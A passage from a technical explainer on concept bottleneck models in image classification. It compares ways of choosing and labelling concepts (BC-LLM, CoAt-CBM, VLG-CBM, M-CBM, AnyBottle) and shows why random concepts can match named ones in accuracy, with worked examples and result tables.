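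An individual mistake can come from a missing concept or a wrongly detected one. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a barn spider that their ImageNet model misclassified as a European garden spider because its list had no concept that separates the two. To fix this, a designer has to add a concept and retrain the model. In another photograph, the model wrongly detected "a hat" and predicted "poke bonnet", a type of hat. Setting the score for "a hat" to 0 was enough to change the prediction to the correct class, "strainer".

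Researchers can't use accuracy to identify a single correct list of concepts. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated a new list for ImageNet, accuracy changed only from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the new model's explanations of the same photographs used partly different concepts and different weights.

### Proposing concepts during the search

When the concept list is written in advance, the designer has to choose concepts before learning from the data which ones matter. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, give the example of predicting which patients will return to hospital. Even "smoking status" has many variants, such as whether the patient has quit, or the broader "substance use". Their method, BC-LLM, keeps only a few concepts at a time and has a language model propose replacements during the search.

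The language model first writes short phrases for each example, such as "diabetes" for a patient's notes, and suggests initial concepts from the phrases that best predict the answer. BC-LLM then repeats four steps:

1. It drops one concept and uses part of the data to find which phrases best predict what the remaining concepts miss.
2. The language model reads those phrases and proposes new concepts as questions, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
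3. The language model answers the proposed questions for every example.
4. The rest of the data decides whether a proposed concept replaces the dropped one.

With a single candidate, the probability of accepting it is

α = min(1, *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, new concepts) / *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, old concepts))

where *y*₁ are the true answers in the part of the data used for the proposal and *y*₂ are the answers in the rest. If the new set of concepts makes the held-out answers twice as probable as the old set did, BC-LLM always accepts it. If it makes them half as probable, BC-LLM accepts it half the time. In practice the language model proposes several candidates at once, and Feng and colleagues use a longer version of the formula.

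BC-LLM sometimes accepts a slightly worse concept set, which keeps it from settling on one too early. It returns a collection of concept sets and averages their predictions. The share of sets that contain a concept shows how well the data supports it. In the hospital model, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sets and "substance dependence" in 6%.

Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search concentrates on the most predictive concepts as the data grows, even if the language model proposes poor ones. But the calculation takes the language model's answers to the questions as given. If the model answers the kidney question wrongly in a way that happens to predict readmission, the search can still select that concept. BC-LLM's uncertainty about which concepts to choose therefore doesn't include uncertainty about whether they were detected correctly. *Uncertainty-aware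 Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) estimates how uncertain each of a language model's labels is, with guarantees that don't depend on the distribution of the data, and uses those estimates when training the CBM.

The main results cover images and medical notes:

- **Birds.** Feng and colleagues split the 200 species into 37 smaller tasks, one per family, and didn't tell the language model that it was classifying birds. BC-LLM's average accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 65.8% for a CBM with human-labelled attributes and 66.4% for a standard network. These differences are well within the margin of error. A CBM with 370 concepts from Label-Free CBM's list reached only 55.5%, although a language model marked its concepts too, so most of that gap probably comes from the choice of concepts.
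- **Simulated outcomes.** For real patient notes, the researchers generated outcomes from five known concepts, such as smoking and unemployment. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a CBM that had the true concepts from the start.
- **Hospital readmission.** Adding four concepts from doctors' notes to a hospital's existing model raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.64 on 500 heart-failure patients. The 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain may be chance. Four clinicians rated the concepts' relevance at 2.5 out of 3 on average, against 2.1 or less for the other methods.

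The search also takes less computation than labelling a long list. With five concepts and five rounds, it requires about 25 batches of language model queries per example, while a fixed list may require labels for hundreds or thousands of concepts.

### Fine detail and competing concepts

CLIP represents a whole image as one vector, which can lose small details such as a wing bar. It also scores each phrase separately, so "yellow belly" and "white belly" can both score high for the same bird. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a model called CoAt-CBM.

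CoAt-CBM learns a separate query vector for each concept to capture detail. It compares the query with CLIP's vectors for the whole image and for small patches of it, then averages those vectors, giving more weight to those that match the query best. The concept score *s* is the cosine similarity between this average and the concept's text vector. The score for a wing bar can therefore depend mainly on the patches that show the wing.

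To make concepts compete, Zhong and colleagues add a loss term:

*L* = −log [ Σ₊ e^(*s*/τ) / (Σ₊ e^(*s*/τ) + Σ₋ e^(*s*/τ)) ]

The sum Σ₊ runs over the concepts listed for the image's class, Σ₋ over all the others, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. Suppose τ is 0.1 and an image scores 0.3 for "yellow belly", which is listed for its class, and 0.2 for "white belly", which isn't. The fraction is then e³ / (e³ + e²) = 0.73. Raising both scores by 0.1 leaves the fraction unchanged, so the model can lower the loss only by widening the gap between the scores.

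Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the highest-scoring concepts matched each photograph. On birds, 37.6% matched without the new loss term and 72.5% with it, while accuracy hardly changed (88.5% and 89.1%). An ordinary loss that treats each concept separately already reached 65.3%, so most of the gain doesn't come from competition between concepts.

They also collected descriptions of each class from specialist websites and had a language model write the concepts from those texts. On a dataset of skin conditions, with plain CLIP scores, the new list alone raised the share of matching concepts from 10.2% to 40.8%.

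The loss term counts every concept on a class's list as present in every image of that class, even those not visible in the photograph. It also treats two concepts as competing if they are merely on different lists. If two species both have yellow bellies but their lists word this differently, the model learns to score one phrase above the other for bellies that look the same. As with the majority vote, a model that recognises the species first could do well on both the loss and the GPT-4o test.

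### Comparing the sources of labels

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using human concept labels where they exist in specialist fields such as medicine, because CLIP may lack enough knowledge of the field. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with CLIP. People label the concepts in 340 images, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the concepts in other images from labelled images close to them in CLIP's vector space. For a property with mutually exclusive values, such as colour, the predicted probabilities add up to 1.

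On skin images, where the concepts were seven types of lesion, this hybrid had an average F1 score of 0.67. Label-Free CBM and VLG-CBM both scored 0.42, and a CBM trained on human labels for every image scored 0.65. On birds, the hybrid scored slightly higher than VLG-CBM (0.82 against 0.79), and Label-Free CBM scored 0.48.

| Method | Who or what decides the list | Who or what marks each example | Cost | Typical error |
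|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM, Koh and colleagues | Experts or an existing set of attributes | Radiologists or crowd workers | Human time for every example | Labellers disagree, or a class's typical value replaces what the image shows |
| Label-Free CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues | GPT-3, then five filters | CLIP similarity | Minutes to 20 hours on one graphics processor | High scores for things that go with the class but aren't visible |
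| VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues | Language model, minus concepts never detected | Object detector | Running the detector on every training image | False detections, and visible concepts marked absent because another class lists them |
| BC-LLM, Feng and colleagues | Language model proposals, tested on data | Language model answering questions | About 25 batches of questions per example | Wrong answers that the search treats as correct |
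| CoAt-CBM, Zhong and colleagues | Language model reading web descriptions | The class label, which marks its whole list as present | Training a query for every concept | Typical concepts scored as present when hidden |
| Hybrid, Debole and colleagues | People or a language model | People for 340 images, a Gaussian process for the rest | A few hours or days of human labelling, depending on the concepts | Mistakes where CLIP's vectors don't separate the concepts |

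In the four fully automatic methods, no person labels the concepts in any training image. Concept accuracy measured against labels from the same source shows only how well the concept layer reproduces those labels. Someone has to check at least a sample of ordinary images by hand to find mistakes in the labels.

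## Why random concepts score almost as well as named ones

Designers who skip that check usually rely on accuracy instead, assuming that concept scores are meaningful if the model predicts the right species from them. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this assumption by building post-hoc CBMs with meaningless concepts.

### Replacing the concepts with random directions

In a post-hoc CBM, each concept is a direction in the space of the backbone's activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced these with random directions, drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean zero and rescaling each direction to length 1. They froze the directions, trained a linear label predictor on the resulting scores, and repeated the test with more and more directions. They compared the results with those of CBMs built with concepts from Broden, ConceptNet and a language model.

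On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. CBMs with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than CBMs with the same number of random directions. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, the bird photographs and a set of synthetic shapes. The researchers also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the original activations from the random scores, and its error fell as the number of directions grew.

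Random words also seem to work as well as real descriptions when the list is long enough. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) replaced GPT-3's descriptions of birds with phrases of one to five randomly chosen English words. With 512 phrases, the random words gave the same accuracy as GPT-3's descriptions. With 64, the random words' accuracy dropped sharply.

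### How the label predictor gets around the names

The zebra network from the post-hoc example shows how this can happen. Its original last layer gives three activations the weights −1, 2 and 1. Suppose the third activation equals the sum of the first two in every photograph. One photograph, with activations (3, 1, 4), has an original total of −3 + 2 + 4 = 3.

Now take two random directions, (1, −1, 2) and (2, 1, −1), and call them "beak" and "wheel". To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the rescaling, so that each score is a plain weighted sum. The photograph then scores 10 for "beak" and 3 for "wheel". With *b* and *w* for the two scores, we can recover all three activations:

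*a*₁ = *w*, *a*₂ = *b* − 3*w*, *a*₃ = *b* − 2*w*

For this photograph, that gives (3, 1, 4) again. Putting these expressions into the original last layer gives

−*w* + 2(*b* − 3*w*) + (*b* − 2*w*) = 3*b* − 9*w*

A label predictor with a weight of 3 on "beak" and −9 on "wheel" therefore produces the original total for every photograph (here, 30 − 27 = 3). Someone reading these weights would conclude that the model treats beaks as evidence for a zebra and wheels as evidence against one.

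Two directions are enough here because the activations vary in only two independent ways. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case. If the activations fill a flat space of *m* dimensions, we can write them as *a* = *Uz*, where *z* is a list of *m* numbers and *U* is a fixed matrix. A matrix *P* of random directions turns them into the scores *ĉ* = *PUz*. With at least *m* random directions, we can almost surely undo this step:

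*a* = *U*(*PU*)⁺*ĉ*

where (*PU*)⁺ is the matrix that recovers *z* from the scores. The label predictor only has to combine this matrix with the weights of the original last layer.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat space. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that projecting activations onto enough random directions keeps the distances between them almost the same. The number of directions required grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. However, recovering activations that lie near a curved surface may take a nonlinear predictor, so the lemma doesn't show that a linear one would succeed.

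Srivastava and colleagues had already proved a result for linear predictors that doesn't depend on the shape of the activations. Take any linear classifier on *d* activations, with weights *v*, and approximate it using *k* random concepts. The expected squared error in its total is at most

λ · (1 − *k*/*d*) · ‖*v*‖² if *k* < *d*, and 0 if *k* ≥ *d*

where λ is the variance of the activations in the direction where they vary most. With 512 activations, 256 random concepts halve this limit and 512 remove the error completely. Both proofs show that suitable weights exist, and the experiments show that ordinary training comes close to finding them.

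### Two linear layers in a row

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace part of the problem to the design of the concept layer. In Label-Free CBM and many similar models, both the concept layer and the label predictor are linear. If *W*ᴄ and *W*ʏ are their weights, then, leaving out constants, the class totals are

*W*ʏ(*W*ᴄ*a*) = (*W*ʏ*W*ᴄ)*a* = *Wa*

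The two layers combine into one matrix, *W*, which acts directly on the activations. In the zebra example, the "beak" and "wheel" weights combine into −15, −12 and 15. These give the same total as the original −1, 2 and 1 on every photograph whose third activation is the sum of the first two. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

One experiment used two concept lists, one made of 2,500 random strings, such as "yeoxs", and the other of words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. A vision-language model called SAIL scored the training images against each list, and a linear concept layer learned to reproduce the scores from the activations of a ResNet-50 backbone. On ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, linear concept bottleneck models reached more than 85% accuracy with either list. A linear classifier trained directly on the activations reached 91.3%.

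A CBM with perfectly accurate linear concepts would collapse in the same way, and the choice of concepts can still matter after the collapse. With only ten concepts, *W* can combine only ten directions, so accuracy would depend heavily on which ten. The problem arises when the list is long enough for *W* to be almost any matrix, because the result of training then need not depend on what the individual concepts mean.

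Tapli and colleagues solve this by splitting the concept layer into two, with a ReLU between them. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which no single matrix can do, so the concept layer and the label predictor no longer merge. With the ReLU, accuracy on ImageNet100 was about 25 points lower for random strings than for relevant concepts, and the accuracy for random strings varied more between runs.

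That is a large improvement, but the random strings still reached about 60% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 1%, compared with 85.47% for the model with relevant concepts. The ReLU makes accuracy depend on the concept list, but a meaningless list is still useful. The original CBMs of 2020 also had nonlinear steps between the pixels and the concepts, and the jointly trained ones still leaked information.

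The ReLU also lowers accuracy somewhat. To recover part of the loss, Tapli and colleagues train the label predictor both to predict the true labels and to imitate the outputs of a linear classifier on the activations. This technique, called distillation, raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47% on ImageNet100 and from 33.64% to 35.44% on Places365. They warn that researchers still need to check distilled models for leakage. The linear classifier uses no concepts, so imitating it may reward any useful information in the concept scores, even if it is unrelated to the concepts' names.

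Their package, CBM-Suite, also includes a way to judge a concept list before training. SAIL scores an image against every concept, and the designer keeps the 100 highest scores and converts them into shares *p*ⱼ that add up to 1. The result is the entropy of these shares:

*H* = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

*H* is highest, at 4.61, when all 100 concepts fit the image equally well, and lower when a few stand out. On ImageNet100, *H* averaged 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On birds, the difference was much smaller, with 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. *H* measures how selectively SAIL responds to a list, which is useful for rejecting irrelevant concepts, but it can't show whether the responses are correct. If SAIL confused boats with water, for example, "boat" would still stand out in photographs of lakes.

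### Testing the scores with the correct rule

Elements is a synthetic dataset of objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. Schmalwasser and colleagues used it to check concept scores directly, because they knew the true concepts in every picture and the exact rule that determines its class. Their task had 36 classes, so guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

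Each concept layer was tested with two label predictors in turn. One learned from the concept scores, and the other applied the correct rule for getting the label from the concepts. If the "red" score actually responds to blue objects, the trained predictor can learn that a high "red" score means a blue object and still get every answer right. The predictor with the correct rule fails because it treats a high "red" score as meaning a red object.

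| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Accuracy with the trained predictor | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

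The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not reveal that some of the concept scores were wrong. The "very different images" were abstract patterns with the same concept names. The concept layer was 98% accurate on those patterns, so testing it on more images of the same kind would not have revealed the problem either.

Concept accuracy can also mislead. The layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels got 85% of the concepts right, but the correct rule scored only 4% with it. Each object has one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given picture. A layer that rarely detects anything will be right about most concepts and still miss the ones that identify the object. Schmalwasser and colleagues did find that Grounding DINO had trouble detecting many of these concepts.

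Meaningful concepts can also score poorly. One concept layer, trained on pictures with several objects, was only 70% accurate on the task, but the correct rule scored 99% with it. Its directions also nearly matched those learned from the task's own images. The layer probably ranked the concepts correctly but had the wrong cut-off between "present" and "absent".

Wrong concepts matter most when a user tries to correct the model. If the predictor has learned that a high "red" score means a blue object, a user who raises the "red" score of a red square pushes the answer towards blue. This problem is separate from leakage, since Schmalwasser and colleagues found signs of leakage even in the model whose concept scores were all correct.

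### Why some labelling errors cancel out

The table shows that the concept layer was still 98% accurate against the correct labels when a random quarter of its training labels were wrong. It agreed with the faulty training labels only 75% of the time because it had learned the concepts rather than the errors.

If someone randomly flips a quarter of the labels for the concept "boat", about 75% of the photographs with a boat and 25% of those without one will be labeled "boat". A concept layer that learns these averages gives scores near 0.75 and 0.25, which are still on the correct sides of 0.5. But if a vision-language model labels every photograph of water "boat", the labels are consistent, so the concept layer learns to detect water. Training on more photographs labeled this way reinforces the mistake.

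Schmalwasser and colleagues turn this into a condition for linear concept layers. Let δⱼ(*x*) be the machine's label for concept *j* minus the true label. Training on the machine's labels gives the same concept layer as training on the true ones if, for every concept *j* and activation *i*,

average of δⱼ(*x*) · *a*ᵢ(*x*) = 0

The condition holds if the labels are perfect or if the errors are unrelated to the activations. In the boat example, some activations respond to water, and the errors occur only in photographs of water, so the average isn't zero.

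Random flips don't strictly meet this condition. A flip can only turn "present" into "absent" or the reverse, so the errors depend on the true concept, which the activations partly encode. The flips pull the two groups of scores towards the middle, to 0.75 and 0.25, but leave the boundary between them roughly where it was. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary if only the yes-or-no answer matters.

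Schmalwasser and colleagues measure the correlation between the errors and each activation to detect systematic errors. They suggest ranking sources of labels by their average correlation, where lower is better. On Elements, the averages were 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Grounding DINO ranks first. But with the correct rule, the order was reversed, and Grounding DINO scored 4%, CLIP 54% and DINOv3 78%. The correlations are too close to support a ranking, and they don't reflect how large the errors are. The method also requires true concept labels for at least a sample of images.

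### Estimating data shift without concept labels

The model trained on abstract patterns had correct labels but the wrong kind of images. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that designers can estimate this problem without any concept labels for the task. They train a simple classifier to tell, from the activations alone, whether an image comes from the concept dataset or from the task. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the two datasets is

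*D* ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

*D* is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (ε = 0.5), 1.6 when its error rate is 10%, and 2 when it is always right.

The distance is useful because of an existing theorem about models trained on one dataset and used on another. In simplified form,

concept error on the task ≤ concept error on the concept dataset + *D*/2 + a remainder

The remainder covers the uncertainty from using a limited number of images and the error of the best single concept layer for both datasets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat this error as negligible because they assume the concept means the same thing in both datasets. If one dataset's annotators use "striped" for any pattern of lines and the other's use it only for parallel bands, *D* could be small even though the concept layer is wrong.

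On Elements, the estimated distance correlated at more than 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy between datasets. A second version of the test used real photographs, matching concepts in Broden to similar ones in the bird data, such as "beak" to "bill". The correlation was above 0.85, but the two datasets gave only four pairings of training and test data.

A large distance is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the concepts are wrong. The classifier may be detecting a difference that hardly affects the concepts, such as the style of the background. A designer who gets a large distance can look for a more similar concept dataset or label some of the task's own images.

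### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced VLG-CBM, accept that a long list of random concepts can give high accuracy. Their answer is to compare models only when each class uses a small number of concepts. They define the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = non-zero weights in the label predictor / number of classes

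To reach a chosen NEC, they gradually relax the penalty on the weights until the average is close to the target, then remove the smallest remaining weights. They recommend an NEC of 5, low enough for a person to check every concept behind an answer.

The limit puts random concepts at a disadvantage. Rebuilding the activations usually takes many random scores, because each score mixes many properties of the image. With five weights, a class can use only five of these mixtures, whereas five well-chosen concepts can describe much of what sets the class apart. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5.

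| Dataset | Backbone | Random concepts | Label-Free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| Birds (CUB) | CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| Birds (CUB) | ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

Named concepts are far ahead in most rows, but their advantage shrinks as the limit rises. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50 backbone, Label-Free CBM leads random concepts by 19 points at an NEC of 5 but by only 6 points on average over six limits from 5 to 30. The Label-Free CBMs that Oikarinen and colleagues built had 25 to 35 weights per class, a range where random concepts do fairly well.

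The last row is an exception. With a ResNet-18 backbone, random concepts beat Label-Free CBM by 15 points on birds and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM. A likely reason is that this backbone had already learned to recognise the 200 species. Its activations separate the species so well that almost any direction helps, and training can choose the five most useful of 512 random directions for each species. A low NEC therefore doesn't always reveal meaningless concepts, so designers should also report a random baseline for the same backbone.

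The limit also makes explanations more complete. People often explain a prediction by listing the concepts that contributed most. Srivastava and colleagues tested this practice on bird classification by keeping only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the predictions of a Label-Free CBM trained without a limit, compared with 0.12% for a VLG-CBM trained with an NEC of 5. A list of the Label-Free CBM's top five concepts would have left out much of what decided its predictions.

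NEC can be unfair to some designs. The method from *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* links every class to every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts for the whole dataset. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 14.64%, half that of random concepts. Tasks with few classes are also restricted, since an NEC of 5 allows a two-class task at most ten concepts in total, however varied the images are. De Santis and colleagues extend the measure with the Number of Contributing Concepts, which counts the concepts that contribute to each decision.

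A good result at a low NEC shows that the concept scores are more useful than random ones, but not that their names are right. If we swapped the names "red belly" and "blue crown" throughout a model, its accuracy and NEC would stay the same. A low NEC doesn't rule out leakage either. The woodpecker model has an NEC of 1 and depends entirely on leaked information. De Santis and colleagues found that VLG-CBM still leaks because its concept labels depend on the image's class.

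Lowering the NEC would not have corrected the Grounding DINO model on Elements either. The limit applies only to the label predictor, which in these models is trained after the concept layer is fixed.

### From synthetic shapes to natural images

Schmalwasser and colleagues ran the random-direction test on CIFAR and on birds, so it applies directly to natural images. The 4% and 21% results come only from simple shapes on a white background and may exaggerate the problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's poor detections to the unfamiliarity of these pictures, since the model was trained on natural images. It does much better on birds, although estimates of its precision there vary widely.

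One model also gave accurate answers despite poor concepts on Shapes3d, the computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes that CLIP labelled badly. Debole and colleagues report that Label-Free CBM had an F1 score of 0.96 for the answer but only 0.57 for the concepts, while a CBM with true concept labels scored 0.99 on both. VLG-CBM scored 0.49 for the answer and 0.54 for the concepts, so its task score alone was enough to show a problem.

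Schmalwasser and colleagues looked for systematic errors in the labels of 50 bird concepts in natural images. The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all had significant correlations with the backbone's activations, while flipping 40% of the labels at random produced no more correlations than chance would. They measured errors against human labels, so some apparent errors may be the human labellers' mistakes.

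These correlations show that the labelling errors on birds aren't random, but not how much damage the errors do. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the correct-rule test, which requires a reliable rule for identifying species from concepts. The human labels for individual photographs don't provide one, since even the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on them usually named the wrong species.

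## Concepts taken from the larger network's own features: M-CBM and AnyBottle

Instead of writing a concept list in advance, bottom-up methods start with patterns that the backbone already represents and name them afterwards.

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) did this for CLIP by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the image encoder's activations. An SAE rebuilds activations from a few directions in a learned dictionary. For example, it could describe the activations (3, 1, 2) as 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1, 0), using two active units with strengths 2 and 1. Rao and colleagues compared each unit's direction with CLIP's vectors for 20,000 common English words and named the unit after the closest word. They trained the SAE once, on a general image collection, and reused its units as the concept layer for ImageNet, Places365 and both CIFAR datasets.

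This procedure names every unit, even if no word fits. Rao and colleagues showed people the images that activated a unit most, and people found less in common among them when the unit's direction was far from its word. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, a photograph of a great grey shrike, the five largest contributions came from units named "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea".

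### Building M-CBM

De Santis and colleagues presented their method, Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It doesn't need CLIP, so it can start from an image classifier trained for the task.

The first step is to train an SAE on the classifier's activations *a*. With *u* for the SAE's units, *E* and *D* for learned matrices, and *b* and *e* for learned constants, the SAE computes

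*u* = ReLU(*E*(*a* − *b*) + *e*)

*â* = *Du* + *b*

and training minimises

average of ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ · Σ*u*ᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most units to zero. The SAE for birds has 512 units, and about 8 are active for an average photograph. The ImageNet SAE has 8,192 units, with about 39 active.

Some units almost never respond to anything. De Santis and colleagues remove them as long as the classifier still works on the reconstructed activations, which they check with

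recovered loss = 1 − [*L*(*â*) − *L*(*a*)] / [*L*(0) − *L*(*a*)]

Here *L* is the classifier's loss when it receives the reconstruction, the original activations, or all zeros. If these losses are 1.2, 1 and 5 respectively, the result is 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95. They accept a drop of about 1% in this figure. The reconstruction from the remaining units preserved 98.4% of the classifier's accuracy on birds and 96.6% on ImageNet.

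In the second step, GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, names each unit. It receives ten images that strongly activate the unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the non-activating images are chosen to resemble the activating ones, so that the name has to capture what separates the two groups. The prompt forbids class names. After merging near-identical names, De Santis and colleagues had 278 concepts for birds, 73 for the ISIC skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

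GPT-4.1 then labels up to 1,000 images for each concept, half of which activate the unit. It labels 25 images at a time, arranged in a grid next to a second grid of reference images that strongly activate the unit. Labelling ImageNet this way cost about $370, whereas labelling one image at a time would have cost $9,250.

In the last step, the backbone stays frozen while they train a linear concept layer on these labels and a linear label predictor, with few weights, on the true classes. The SAE is used only to supply the names and help choose the images to label, and is not part of the finished model.

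### Counting the concepts behind one decision

A low NEC, the average number of non-zero weights per class, may allow too few concepts for a varied class. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes both peeled fruit and plants in a field. Each photograph needs only a few concepts, but the two kinds of photograph need different ones.

De Santis and colleagues therefore count concepts per decision. A concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight, ignoring the sign. The Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC) is

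NCC = average, over images and classes, of the smallest *n* for which the *n* largest contributions add up to at least τ of the total

with τ usually set at 0.95. In M-CBM's explanation of the shrike photograph, the contributions are 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", 1.75 for "gray body with white underparts", 1.60 for "white wingbars on gray wings", 0.30 for "dark cap with pale cheek" and 0.23 for "light gray body, black wings". The other 273 concepts add up to zero. The total is 8.52, and 95% of that is 8.09. The three largest contributions reach 7.99 and the four largest reach 8.29, so this decision counts as 4.

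At τ = 1, the NCC equals the NEC. At an NCC of 5, the skin-lesion model used 47 concepts across its seven classes, compared with 29 at an NEC of 5, and its accuracy was about three points higher.

### Accuracy at the same NCC

The table shows accuracy at an NCC of 5. For skin lesions, it shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that the most common diagnosis doesn't dominate. The Discover-then-Name row uses the better of two CLIP backbones, while the other CBMs use the same backbone as the original classifier.

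| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.67% | 75.37% | 76.15% |
| Label-Free CBM | 58.08% | 64.29% | 62.20% |
| Discover-then-Name CBM | 48.12% | 42.47% | 60.23% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.12% | 64.63% | not run |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 70.14% | 72.18% |

M-CBM is the most accurate CBM on all three datasets, but it scores between 3 and 5 points below the original classifier. In MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis acknowledges the gap: "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours." M-CBM uses an average of five concepts per prediction, and those concepts need to cover only 95% of the total contribution, although the article describes five as a limit.

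The table includes a modified VLG-CBM because the original checks an image only for the concepts of its own class. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the original's bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still nearly matched the black-box classifier while using only one or two concepts per decision. The modified version removes this shortcut by checking every concept in every image, but doing so for ImageNet would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

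M-CBM also leaks. When random phrases replaced its concept names, it was clearly less accurate at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about as accurate at 10 or more. Accuracy at a high NCC is therefore weak evidence that the concepts matter. De Santis and colleagues say that limiting the NCC controls leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and suggest that further bottleneck layers might help.

De Santis and colleagues expected concepts taken from the backbone to be easier to learn, and the concept scores seem to support this. On birds, M-CBM's scores had an average AUC of 90.0% against its own labels, compared with 62.0% for the modified VLG-CBM against its labels. But the two methods also use different labelling models. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, M-CBM's AUC fell to 74.5% on birds. On skin lesions it fell from 80.6% to 74.4%, almost the same as VLG-CBM's 73.4%. Accuracy on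 ImageNet fell to 56.76%, below that of Label-Free CBM. InternVL3.5 gave many units the same generic names, which left only 1,768 concepts after merging. Much of M-CBM's advantage therefore depends on how well the language model names and labels the features, not only on where the features come from.

### AnyBottle: adding the concept that explains the most disagreement

M-CBM keeps nearly every feature that the SAE finds and relies on the label predictor to filter out most of them. Stammer and colleagues designed AnyBottle to build a short list of concepts from the start. It uses a large teacher network to select the concepts that a small student model needs.

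For images, the concept pool is an SAE with 8,192 units, trained on a frozen CLIP-based backbone. The teacher is a two-layer network trained on the same backbone's activations. Before selection, Stammer and colleagues adjust the SAE for each task so that the teacher gives similar outputs for the original and reconstructed activations.

Let *Y* be the table of the teacher's outputs, with one row per training image and one column per class. Let *C* hold the values of the concepts selected so far, plus a column of ones for the constant. Each round finds the weights *W* that bring *CW* as close as possible to *Y*, and computes what remains:

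*R* = *Y* − *CW*

*R* is the residual, the part of the teacher's outputs that the selected concepts can't account for. A candidate concept with values *c*ⱼ across the images then receives the score

*s*ⱼ = ‖*c*ⱼᵀ*R*‖ / ‖*c*ⱼ‖

and the concept with the highest score joins the list.

The invented example below has one class, "chainsaw", and four photographs, two of which show machines. The only concept selected so far is "machine", so the best fit gives both machine photographs the average of their totals and the other two photographs the average of theirs.

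| Photograph | Teacher's total | "Machine" | Fitted total | Residual | "Toothed chain" | "Grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw on a lawn | 8 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Petrol pump | 4 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Golf ball on a lawn | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Church | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Toothed chain" scores 2/1 = 2, and "grass" scores (2 + 0)/√2 = 1.41, so AnyBottle adds "toothed chain". With a constant of 2 and weights of 2 for "machine" and 4 for "toothed chain", the student now reproduces all four totals.

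If the golf ball had been on sand, the "grass" column would have been identical to the "toothed chain" column, and the two concepts would have tied. The formula can't distinguish between concepts that always occur together, whichever one affects the teacher. AnyBottle reduces this problem by limiting the candidates. It takes the images with the largest residuals and estimates which patches of each image influence the teacher's answer but not the student's. It then considers only concepts active in those patches. If the lawn had no influence on the teacher, "grass" would probably not be a candidate.

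The rounds end when the student's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or when new concepts stop helping. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added a toothed-chain concept that helped the student recognize chainsaws, and the fifteenth added a small-spheres concept that helped it recognize golf balls.

### Using fewer concepts for easy images

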